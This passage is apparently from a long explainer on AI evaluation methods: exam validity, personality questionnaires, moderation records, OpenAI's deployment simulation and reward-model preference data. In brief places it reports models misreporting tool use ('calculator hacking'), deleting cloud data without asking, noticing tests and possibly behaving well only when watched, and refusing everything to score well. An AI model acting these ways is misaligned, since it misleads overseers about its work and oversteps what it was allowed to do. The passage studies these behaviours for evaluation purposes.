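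The test conditions differed too. For the medical exam, the researchers supplied the images that go with some questions, and the models got 89.9% of those questions right, compared with 96.6% of the rest. For the nursing and pharmacy exams, the researchers supplied only the text, and the models got 71.2% of the image questions right, compared with 95.1% of the rest. Each comparison included only 24 image questions, and the exams differ in other ways, so the missing images may not explain the whole drop. But the models still answered most of these questions correctly without the images, so a right answer to such a question is weak evidence that a model can interpret a medical image.

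García-Hidalgo and colleagues could not run a formal test of invariance because they had only totals for the candidates, not each person's answers. They ran each configuration once and did not check for contamination. The exams were recent, but the models could have trained on similar questions from earlier years. The results also come from a single year of exams in one country.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with different exams and more models. They took questions with known human difficulty from the American medical licensing exam, the SAT and Cambridge English reading tests, and asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find each one. The estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty. The team then fitted the Rasch model to the models' own answers to the questions,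 and the resulting order of difficulty matched the human order even less well than the estimates did.

Invariance can also fail when only models are compared. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how models handle the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school maths problems, were significantly easier or harder in other languages than in English after adjusting for overall differences. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, the figure was 31.8%. Two models that get the same score in different languages may therefore differ in ability.

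GPT-5.2 did answer 94.8% of the Spanish questions correctly, but the evidence above weakens the comparison with human candidates. An exam of about 200 questions can assess knowledge of a whole profession partly because a person who gets the hard questions right has usually mastered the easier material too. If different material is hard for models, examiners' experience with people is a poor guide to how well a model would answer questions that aren't on the exam.

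### Questionnaires about a model's character

Unlike exam questions, personality and values questionnaires have no right answers. They ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I value cooperation over competition". Researchers also give them to models to describe the models' character. The questionnaires are easy to run, and a model that scores as agreeable and emotionally stable seems safe.

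*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) argues for this approach. The researchers gave 18 models two questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They varied the instructions and added short biographies to the prompts. The larger models trained to follow instructions gave consistent answers, and their scores were related to their scores on other questionnaires much as people's are. When the researchers prompted a model to have a particular personality, the social media posts it wrote changed to match.

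But the researchers added the biographies to make the answers vary. Their results show that a model can consistently play the character in its prompt. A claim about alignment needs evidence of how the model behaves without an assigned character.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, values and anxiety, without assigning the models a character. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then looked for patterns across all 45. A single component, which gives each model one number, explained 47.1% of the variance between models across the questionnaires. The next component explained 12.0%.

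The main component partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about having feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, and partly how socially desirable the answers are. Models disagreed less on many of the inner-experience statements when the researchers asked them to answer as a typical human. Human raters scored 289 questions on six properties, including inner experience and social desirability. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the questions were linked to the component.

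The 47.1% figure may make models look more one-dimensional than they are, because reducing a questionnaire on five traits to one score discards differences between the traits. The study also has no comparison group of people who answered all 45 questionnaires, so it can't show that human answers have less in common.

Even so, several good questionnaire results may not be separate evidence of alignment. Scores for empathy, mindfulness and emotional control all had correlations above 0.9 with the main component, ignoring sign. If a new model scores better on all three, its character may have improved in three ways, or only the way it talks about itself may have changed. Plisiecki and colleagues warn against substituting these scores for safety tests on specific tasks.

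Perhaps human questionnaires ask models about the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 questions about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated 300 of them for the same traits.

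The correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated them averaged 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Disagreement between raters limits how high this correlation can go, but the limit is between 0.55 and 0.78 depending on the trait, well above that average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, probably the trait most relevant to safety, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

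With only 25 models and 20 prompts, the results for individual traits are imprecise, and a modest link could exist for some of them. But the low average seriously weakens any claim that a model is cautious based on its own description of itself. Contreras also asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible actions, and the models' scores on these had almost no relation to their scores on the agree-or-disagree questions.

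Using another AI model to check the self-descriptions could make matters worse. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a developer who relied on AI judges could wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked.

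### The argument against human tests

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait is an "ontological error". This is close to what philosophers call a category error, ascribing a property to the wrong kind of thing. They compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

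The researchers argue that a human test can't show that models have personalities until someone has established measurement invariance. The robot comparison suggests the stronger claim that models don't have personalities, but the researchers accept that nobody can prove this.

Psychologists build a test by writing questions for a particular population and keeping those whose answers vary with the intended trait. On one personality questionnaire, for example, people rate how well the description "inventive, finds clever ways to do things" fits them. In a sample of 470 people, the answer had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, meaning the trait explained about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

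A model's average score can be close to the human average even if the model answers at random or agrees with everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, and random answers average 3. A model that strongly agrees with every statement also averages about 3, because the questionnaire reverses the scoring for about half of them. For example, strong agreement counts as 5 for "I am outgoing" but 1 for "I am quiet".

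The GPT-4 example is weaker than the general argument because the human loading describes differences between 470 people, whereas the GPT-4 loading describes random variation in one model's answers. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable, and report that they also did not find invariance when they created variation in other ways.

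They apply the same reasoning to professional exams and to benchmarks presented as measures of intelligence. They accept using benchmarks to rank models but object to treating the scores as measurements of a human-like trait. They propose developing tests for traits on which models really differ. Contreras's questionnaire was an attempt at this, and its results suggest that choosing better traits isn't enough if the test still relies on the model's self-reports.

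### Can a score be useful without measuring the trait?

One reply to Sühr and colleagues is that a score can be useful without measuring a human trait. If models with high agreeableness scores flatter users more, a developer can use the questionnaire as a quick check for flattery, whatever "agreeableness" means for a model. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on the score predicting behaviour.

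So far, personality questionnaires have predicted models' behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology experiments. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, about what chance would give. A link in the opposite direction could still be useful if it were the same for every model, so the 52% figure alone doesn't show that the questionnaires are useless. Stronger evidence against them is that prompting a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score but barely affected how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

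More specific questions predict a model's behaviour better, at least within one conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed along with its answers. The table shows the average correlations.

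| Behaviour | Questions and task in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in the same conversation, the link between them averaged 0.40 for the first three behaviours, not far below the 0.47 typical of studies that compare people's intentions with their behaviour. The Big Five questions predicted almost nothing. When the questionnaire and the test were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall. The link for sycophancy disappeared because the models' behaviour changed, while their answers to the questions stayed fairly similar. Apparently, answering the questionnaire had influenced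 what the models did later in the same conversation.

The results for honesty give the reply some support and, surprisingly, so do those for implicit bias. When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers. The score predicted behaviour fairly well in both settings, but taking it at face value would have led to the wrong conclusion.

These correlations concern changes within a single model. To choose between two models, a developer needs to know whether the one with the better score also behaves better, and Contreras found little sign of that. Good evidence would come from giving questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations and having people rate the behaviour or a program count it. Researchers would also need to set the prediction rule in advance and test it on models they had not used to develop it.

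The questionnaire should also beat simpler methods. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer surveys in the role of real Lithuanian employees. On a scale of similarity to human data, the best model scored 0.81, while a statistical method with no language model scored 0.82. For a questionnaire about a model's character, the obvious simpler method to compare against is giving the model a few realistic tasks and seeing what it does.

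## What can moderation records show about a model's safety?

Social networks and chatbot companies keep records of what people wrote and what moderators did about it, so they have millions of realistic cases. Developers can use these records to test how well a model moderates, by comparing its verdicts with the original ones, or how the model itself behaves, by having it reply to the old conversations.

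### What a moderation record contains

A typical moderation record contains the post, the reason it was flagged, the action the platform took and the rule it applied. Usually a user has reported the post, or a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, has given it a high score. Platforms keep these records to enforce their rules quickly and consistently.

The social network Bluesky publishes its posts and moderation labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluesky labels images. A commercial classifier gives each image 128 scores, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. A score of at least 0.96 for self-harm leads to a "self-harm" label, and a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity leads to a "porn" label. Human moderators decide which posts are rude, intolerant or threatening.

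Bluesky's moderation labels don't always mean that a post broke the rules. Bluesky allows consensual adult content as long as it has the right label, and its "nudity" label covers artistic nudes with no sexual intent. An evaluator who treats every labelled post as unsafe would count some nude paintings as harmful.

Fixed thresholds make enforcement fast, but an image that scores 0.95 for self-harm falls below the threshold and gets no label, even if a person would easily see the problem. Records also tend to lack context. Whether a reply is rude can depend on the conversation above it, and the harmful part of a post may be behind a link. Records often omit the reasons for a decision too, and Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow.

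Policies also change, while old labels usually don't get updated. A model that correctly applies today's policy will disagree with some decisions from two years ago, and the evaluation will count each disagreement as an error. Results also depend heavily on how much of the policy the model is given. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only Bluesky's short label definitions, the models flagged far too many ordinary posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. A model may therefore disagree with a platform's moderators because it hasn't seen their rules, which run to about 3,000 words at Bluesky and 26,000 at Meta.

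### Harm that nobody flagged

Moderation records include only posts that a user or a classifier flagged. A harmful post that neither flagged has no entry, so the records can't be used to distinguish it from an unflagged harmless post.

To measure what Bluesky misses, Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025 and chose four samples of 1,000. Two of the researchers judged every sampled post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

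| Sample | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | An equal number from each month | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Labelled posts, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a platform has one million posts and moderates 1% of them. The 1% is assumed, but it is close to the share of collected posts that had a Bluesky label (11.9 million of 1.14 billion). If 83.7% of the 10,000 moderated posts are harmful, the platform has caught 8,370 harmful posts. If 2.7% of all posts are harmful, there are 27,000 harmful posts. The 2.7% comes from a random sample of all posts, including moderated ones, so the 27,000 includes the 8,370. The platform has caught 31% of the harmful posts and missed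 18,630. An auditor who read every moderation record would find the 1,630 harmless posts that were labeled, but none of the 18,630 harmful posts the platform missed.

The 31% is a rough figure. With 27 unsafe posts in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.8% to 3.9%, which would put the share caught between 21% and 47%. The moderated sample also gives all nine labels equal weight, whereas a few labels dominate on Bluesky, so the 83.7% may not hold for moderated posts in general.

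Majumdar and colleagues also give a lower, direct estimate, in which Bluesky's labels caught 12% of the harmful posts in the random sample. The percentages they report for different models all fit a total of 24 harmful posts, so the labels probably caught three, and the true share could be from about 3% to 32%. Either way, Bluesky seems to have missed most of the posts the researchers considered unsafe.

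The near-moderated sample includes some of the unsafe posts that moderation missed. The researchers searched 40 million posts for the closest unlabelled match to each moderated one, and judged about a third of the matches unsafe. However, this search only finds harm that resembles something Bluesky has already labelled.

### How selection distorts a test

Moderated posts make a poor test of a model's judgement. Majumdar and colleagues scored models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flags):

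F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the moderated posts, four leading models all had an F1 score of 0.92. A program that flagged every post would score 0.91, with a precision of 0.837 and a recall of 1, so the test barely rewards telling harmful posts from harmless ones. On the random posts, the same models scored from 0.41 (GPT-5.6) to 0.60 (Gemini 3.5), and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22.

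Leaving harmless posts out of a test can reverse the ranking of models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined about 200 items from each of seven older safety datasets, half of them harmful and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama would score 92% and OLMo 46% on a test made up only of confirmed violations, but on the balanced set OLMo answered 68% correctly and Llama 54%.

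Neither model would make a good moderator, because Llama would overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms and OLMo would let through over half of the harmful material. Testing on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items reveals both faults, but harmful posts are rare in real traffic. If 2.7% of posts were harmful and Llama made errors at the same rates, only about 3% of the posts it flagged would be harmful.

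### From what people post to what a model replies

A model that recognises harmful posts may still write harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything when used as a moderator, but it could still answer a dangerous question. To test how a model itself behaves, evaluators have to give it prompts and judge its answers.

A moderator's label on a prompt can't be used to grade a model's response, because the tone of a message is a poor guide to the danger of answering it. Somebody who swears at length about their landlord probably needs sympathy and perhaps some legal information. But a helpful answer to a polite question about how to secretly read a partner's private messages could enable abuse.

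A full answer may be fine even when the prompt contains material that would break the rules if the model had produced it unasked. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful replies, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so the grader had been marking acceptable replies as failures.

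The danger can also lie in a conversation as a whole. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. A record of one post and one label can't represent such a case.

### Labels depend on who applies them

The two researchers who judged the Bluesky posts agreed well overall, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. They disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 moderated posts, 31 of the random ones and none of the posts from verified organisations, so the overall score depends partly on how many easy posts the samples contain.

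Majumdar and colleagues also looked at posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed. Two researchers judged which model had made the better decision, but their agreement was only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time, so losing a mark on such a post does not clearly show that a model made a mistake.

Dataset makers often remove difficult cases. ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, includes human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. For Safety-Flag, Hu counted ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the statements rated 3. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline statements on which a moderator most needs good judgement.

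Research on toxic language has found that certain errors affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to label such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect. A model that matched the original labels perfectly would therefore also reproduce the annotators' misreadings.

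Classifiers can also score the same text differently over time. Many researchers have measured the toxicity of models' writing with Perspective API, an online tool that its owners regularly retrain. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) rescored the models on a popular benchmark with a newer version of the tool, and their ranking changed.

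### OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations

OpenAI first built a test from moderation scores in 2024, when it evaluated its o1 models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each category of harm, it took the 200 conversations its moderation tool scored highest and checked whether the o1 models' replies were safe. WildChat's creators had gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

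The conversations that the moderation tool scores as most harmful are probably the easiest for a model to recognise and refuse. Good results on them are evidence that a model handles blatant requests well. They provide little evidence of how it handles a polite question about a partner's messages, which would probably score too low to be included.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a harder test set, the Production Benchmarks, because models were getting close to perfect scores on its older tests. The set contains conversations that resemble difficult examples from OpenAI's live products, and it focuses on cases that OpenAI's existing models had not handled well. The main metric, `not_unsafe`, is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. A model that refused every request would score extremely well, so the metric needs to be paired with a separate test for unnecessary refusals.

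OpenAI tests the model by itself, without the filters ChatGPT uses. The April card for GPT-5.5 reports results from these tests, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's flagship model.

| Category | GPT-5.5 (April card) | GPT-5.5 (July card) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
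| Gore | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual content | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.948 |

GPT-5.5's scores in the two columns differ by up to 4.6 points. OpenAI explains that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary between runs. In the first category, GPT-5.5's newer score is further from its own earlier score than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

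In July, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one, but the scores it lists in the hate row for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to their April scores for hate alone. Apparently it did not re-run these models on the merged set. If so, GPT-5.5's perfect score and GPT-5.4's 0.943 in that row come from different tests.

The largest drop is in gore. Every gore score in the two cards matches a whole number of replies out of 65, so the set probably contains 65 conversations. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46 and GPT-5.5 passed 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, passed about 38, which is harder to attribute to chance.

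Building a test from past failures also disadvantages the models that failed. Suppose two models each give a bad reply to 5% of prompts, with no overlap between the two sets. If a developer builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, though they are equally safe. The effect would be smaller in practice, because models share many failures and their replies vary between attempts. But a new model can still look better than an old one on such a test just because it fails on different prompts.

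Scores on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks show how often a model still fails on the kinds of request that gave earlier models trouble. OpenAI warns that these error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Testing on hard requests also lets evaluators find failures by reading fewer replies. If a model breaks the harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 ordinary replies, as OpenAI later estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator would have to read about 11,600 of them to find one violation.

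### Replaying ordinary conversations

To estimate how often a model misbehaves in normal use, OpenAI needed ordinary conversations rather than difficult ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took anonymised conversations broadly typical of recent GPT-5.4 traffic, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. An automated grader then checked the new replies. OpenAI had piloted this approach with GPT-5.4.

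OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.5 and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break OpenAI's harassment policy. It called the method experimental, partly because replaying those conversations with GPT-5.4 did not always reproduce the rates in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had tested the method more thoroughly and was calling it deployment simulation. It sampled conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the last reply, and estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. That is 85% lower than the earlier estimate, but OpenAI had changed its procedure so much that the two figures are not comparable.

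For a fair comparison, OpenAI ran the new procedure with both models. Most categories showed no clear change. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and forbidden replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI's test had a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in each category, and OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at once. With ten categories, that would produce one false alarm on average, so at least one of the two findings could be noise.

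The two kinds of test gave different results for sexual content. GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly less often than GPT-5.5 on the Production Benchmarks (5.2% against 5.6%), but more often in the simulation of ordinary use. Its failure rate on the Production Benchmarks, the hard set, was more than 70 times its estimated rate of 0.07% in ordinary use. It would be badly misleading to quote the 5.2% as the risk to a typical user, or the 0.07% as the risk when somebody is trying to get forbidden material.

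The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the change of emphasis, arguing that it matters little if people can trick a model into hateful statements as long as such statements are rare in practice. That is reasonable for insults, whose total harm depends mostly on how many there are. It is less convincing for help with a serious attack, because one success could do more harm than a thousand rude replies, and the person asking will word their requests to get that help.

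### Do the simulations predict real use?

OpenAI can check a simulation after a model is released by running the same grader on real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deception about tool use, and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

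The error in each prediction was the larger of the predicted and real rates divided by the smaller. A prediction of 10 in 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20 in 100,000. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. On a logarithmic scale, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across three releases. The kinds of misbehaviour that were more common in reality therefore tended to be more common in the simulation, even when the exact rates were wrong.

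The simulation was much better than the hard prompts at predicting whether forbidden content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times, which is about what a coin toss would achieve. This is strong evidence against using scores on deliberately hard prompts to forecast ordinary behaviour. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer cannot use the 12 out of 13 result to judge how far to trust a particular forecast.

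Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was not better overall on the measure they had chosen in advance. Where rates had changed a lot, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many respects, so a forecast of no change was hard to improve on.

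The worst error involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say they have since fixed one likely cause. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked this by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, and the typical error was a factor of only 1.2. That check doesn't show whether people will use a new model differently.

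Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would be less likely to notice one in the simulation.

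### Newer practice

In August 2026, OpenAI updated two of its GPT-5.6 models and ran their safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way. This brings the test conditions closer to typical use, even when the prompts are unusual.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra still includes the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI now calls the main metric the safe completion rate, and it covers the model's actions as well as its words. The card also compares how safely models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones, so a model could no longer appear successful by refusing everything.

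This card's section on safe replies has no forecast of forbidden content in ChatGPT like the one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI used deployment simulation for coding work by its own staff. It replayed 54,218 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers'.

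Simulations are harder to make realistic when the model uses tools, because another model has to invent many of the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Leaving out the tasks in which either model voiced such a suspicion did not remove GPT-6 Astra's advantage. But the replayed tasks were easier to distinguish from real use than replayed chats, which were nearly indistinguishable from it.

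Evaluators outside a company can rarely run these simulations, since labs usually cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a public substitute, replaying 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is useful to an outside auditor with no better data, but too unreliable to settle a close comparison. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

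### What a simulation can't find

Deployment simulation greatly reduces the selection problem in the Bluesky example. It samples conversations whether or not anybody flagged them, so it can reveal a harmful reply from the new model even if the user never complained and the old model's replies were harmless.

The sample still includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' products. Someone planning a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of sharing data, so the worst requests may well be rarer in the sample than in real use.

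Very rare harms are likely to be missing as well. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Finding no violations in 100,000 replies is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 per billion. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and adjusting for this afterwards, which would help with rare harms that come from familiar kinds of request.

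Replaying old conversations would not help with harms that depend on a new capability, because those conversations come from people who knew what the old model could do. If a new model is the first that can carry out a particular fraud, few people will have asked its predecessor for help with it, so there will be little or nothing to replay. The old model's replies also stay in the conversation, so if GPT-5.5 refused a request early on, GPT-5.6 continues a discussion that has already taken a safer course. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments involved successive models from the same family.

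Finally, every rate depends on OpenAI's own policies and on an AI grader. If OpenAI relaxed its policy on gore, the measured violation rate would fall even if the model stayed the same. The grader's mistakes distort the rate more when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies break a rule and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a thousand. It will flag about 100 acceptable replies along with the 10 violations, so the reported rate will be about 11 times the true rate unless someone corrects for these errors.

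Checking the forecast against real traffic wouldn't reveal the grader's errors, because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. A grader that mistook translations for hate speech would inflate the rate in both the simulation and real use, so the two rates would still match.

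## What does human preference data show about alignment?

A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person chose. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

People's choices between replies can also serve as an evaluation. A reward model does well if it gives the higher score to the reply that people chose, and a chatbot does well if people choose its replies over another chatbot's. Good results do not necessarily show alignment, meaning that the model does what people want without causing harm.

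### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected one of the best-known preference datasets. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and asked it for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The main dataset has about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

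Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

A reward model turns these choices into scores with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form as the Rasch model for exams, with the rival reply's score in place of the question's difficulty. If two replies have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. A reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

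Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten points to every reply's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes acceptable. The labels are also relative. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and one reply gives a full plan while the other gives a few useful hints. A worker looking for the more harmful reply picks the full plan, so the hints go into the training data as the better reply, although they are harmful too. Similarly, when two replies to a cooking question are both excellent, one of them is still labelled as worse. Anthropic's data has no ties, and it leaves out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

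A model can therefore win nearly all its comparisons and still be unsafe, if the replies it competes with are worse.

### Held-back pairs as a test

The simplest way to test a reward model is to hold back some of the pairs during training. Anthropic usually held back 5%. The score is the share of these pairs in which the reward model ranks the reply the worker chose higher, and guessing would give 50%. It measures how well the reward model predicts the same workers' choices between replies from the same chatbots.

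Bai and colleagues used a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to check whether their reward models had learned anything more general. The reward model got 86% right, against a reported human average of 75%. Its worst mistake was on a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply was an admission of not knowing and a suggestion to search the web. The other was a fluent explanation that included false statements, such as that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538, and 270 is a majority). The reward model scored the fluent reply far higher, possibly because the researchers had written it themselves and the model had trained only on replies from language models.

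RewardBench (2024) made this kind of test public. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts with two replies each, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Its developers took many of the pairs from older chatbot benchmarks and checked the labels by hand. They also added pairs of correct and faulty programs, and pairs that test when a model should refuse.

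Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original *RewardBench*. Most of its 1,865 prompts have four replies, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25% on them. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1%, scoring 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so they are unlikely to have been in anyone's training data.

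Few of the labels in RewardBench 2 are human preferences. Two language models judge whether a reply is factually accurate, and a program checks whether it follows a precise instruction. For maths, Malik and colleagues took the most common answer as correct and then checked every item by hand. They chose this approach because preferences are subjective. The score is easier to interpret as a result, but it now measures how well a reward model recognises correct replies, whether or not people would have chosen them.

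### The limit set by disagreement

When the labels do come from people, their disagreement limits how well a reward model can score. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the people who labelled the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. The annotators for *RMB* (2024), another reward model benchmark, agreed 70% of the time on which reply was more helpful.

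Suppose every pair has one reply that is truly better, and each annotator picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree if they are both right or both wrong, so for 70% agreement:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70

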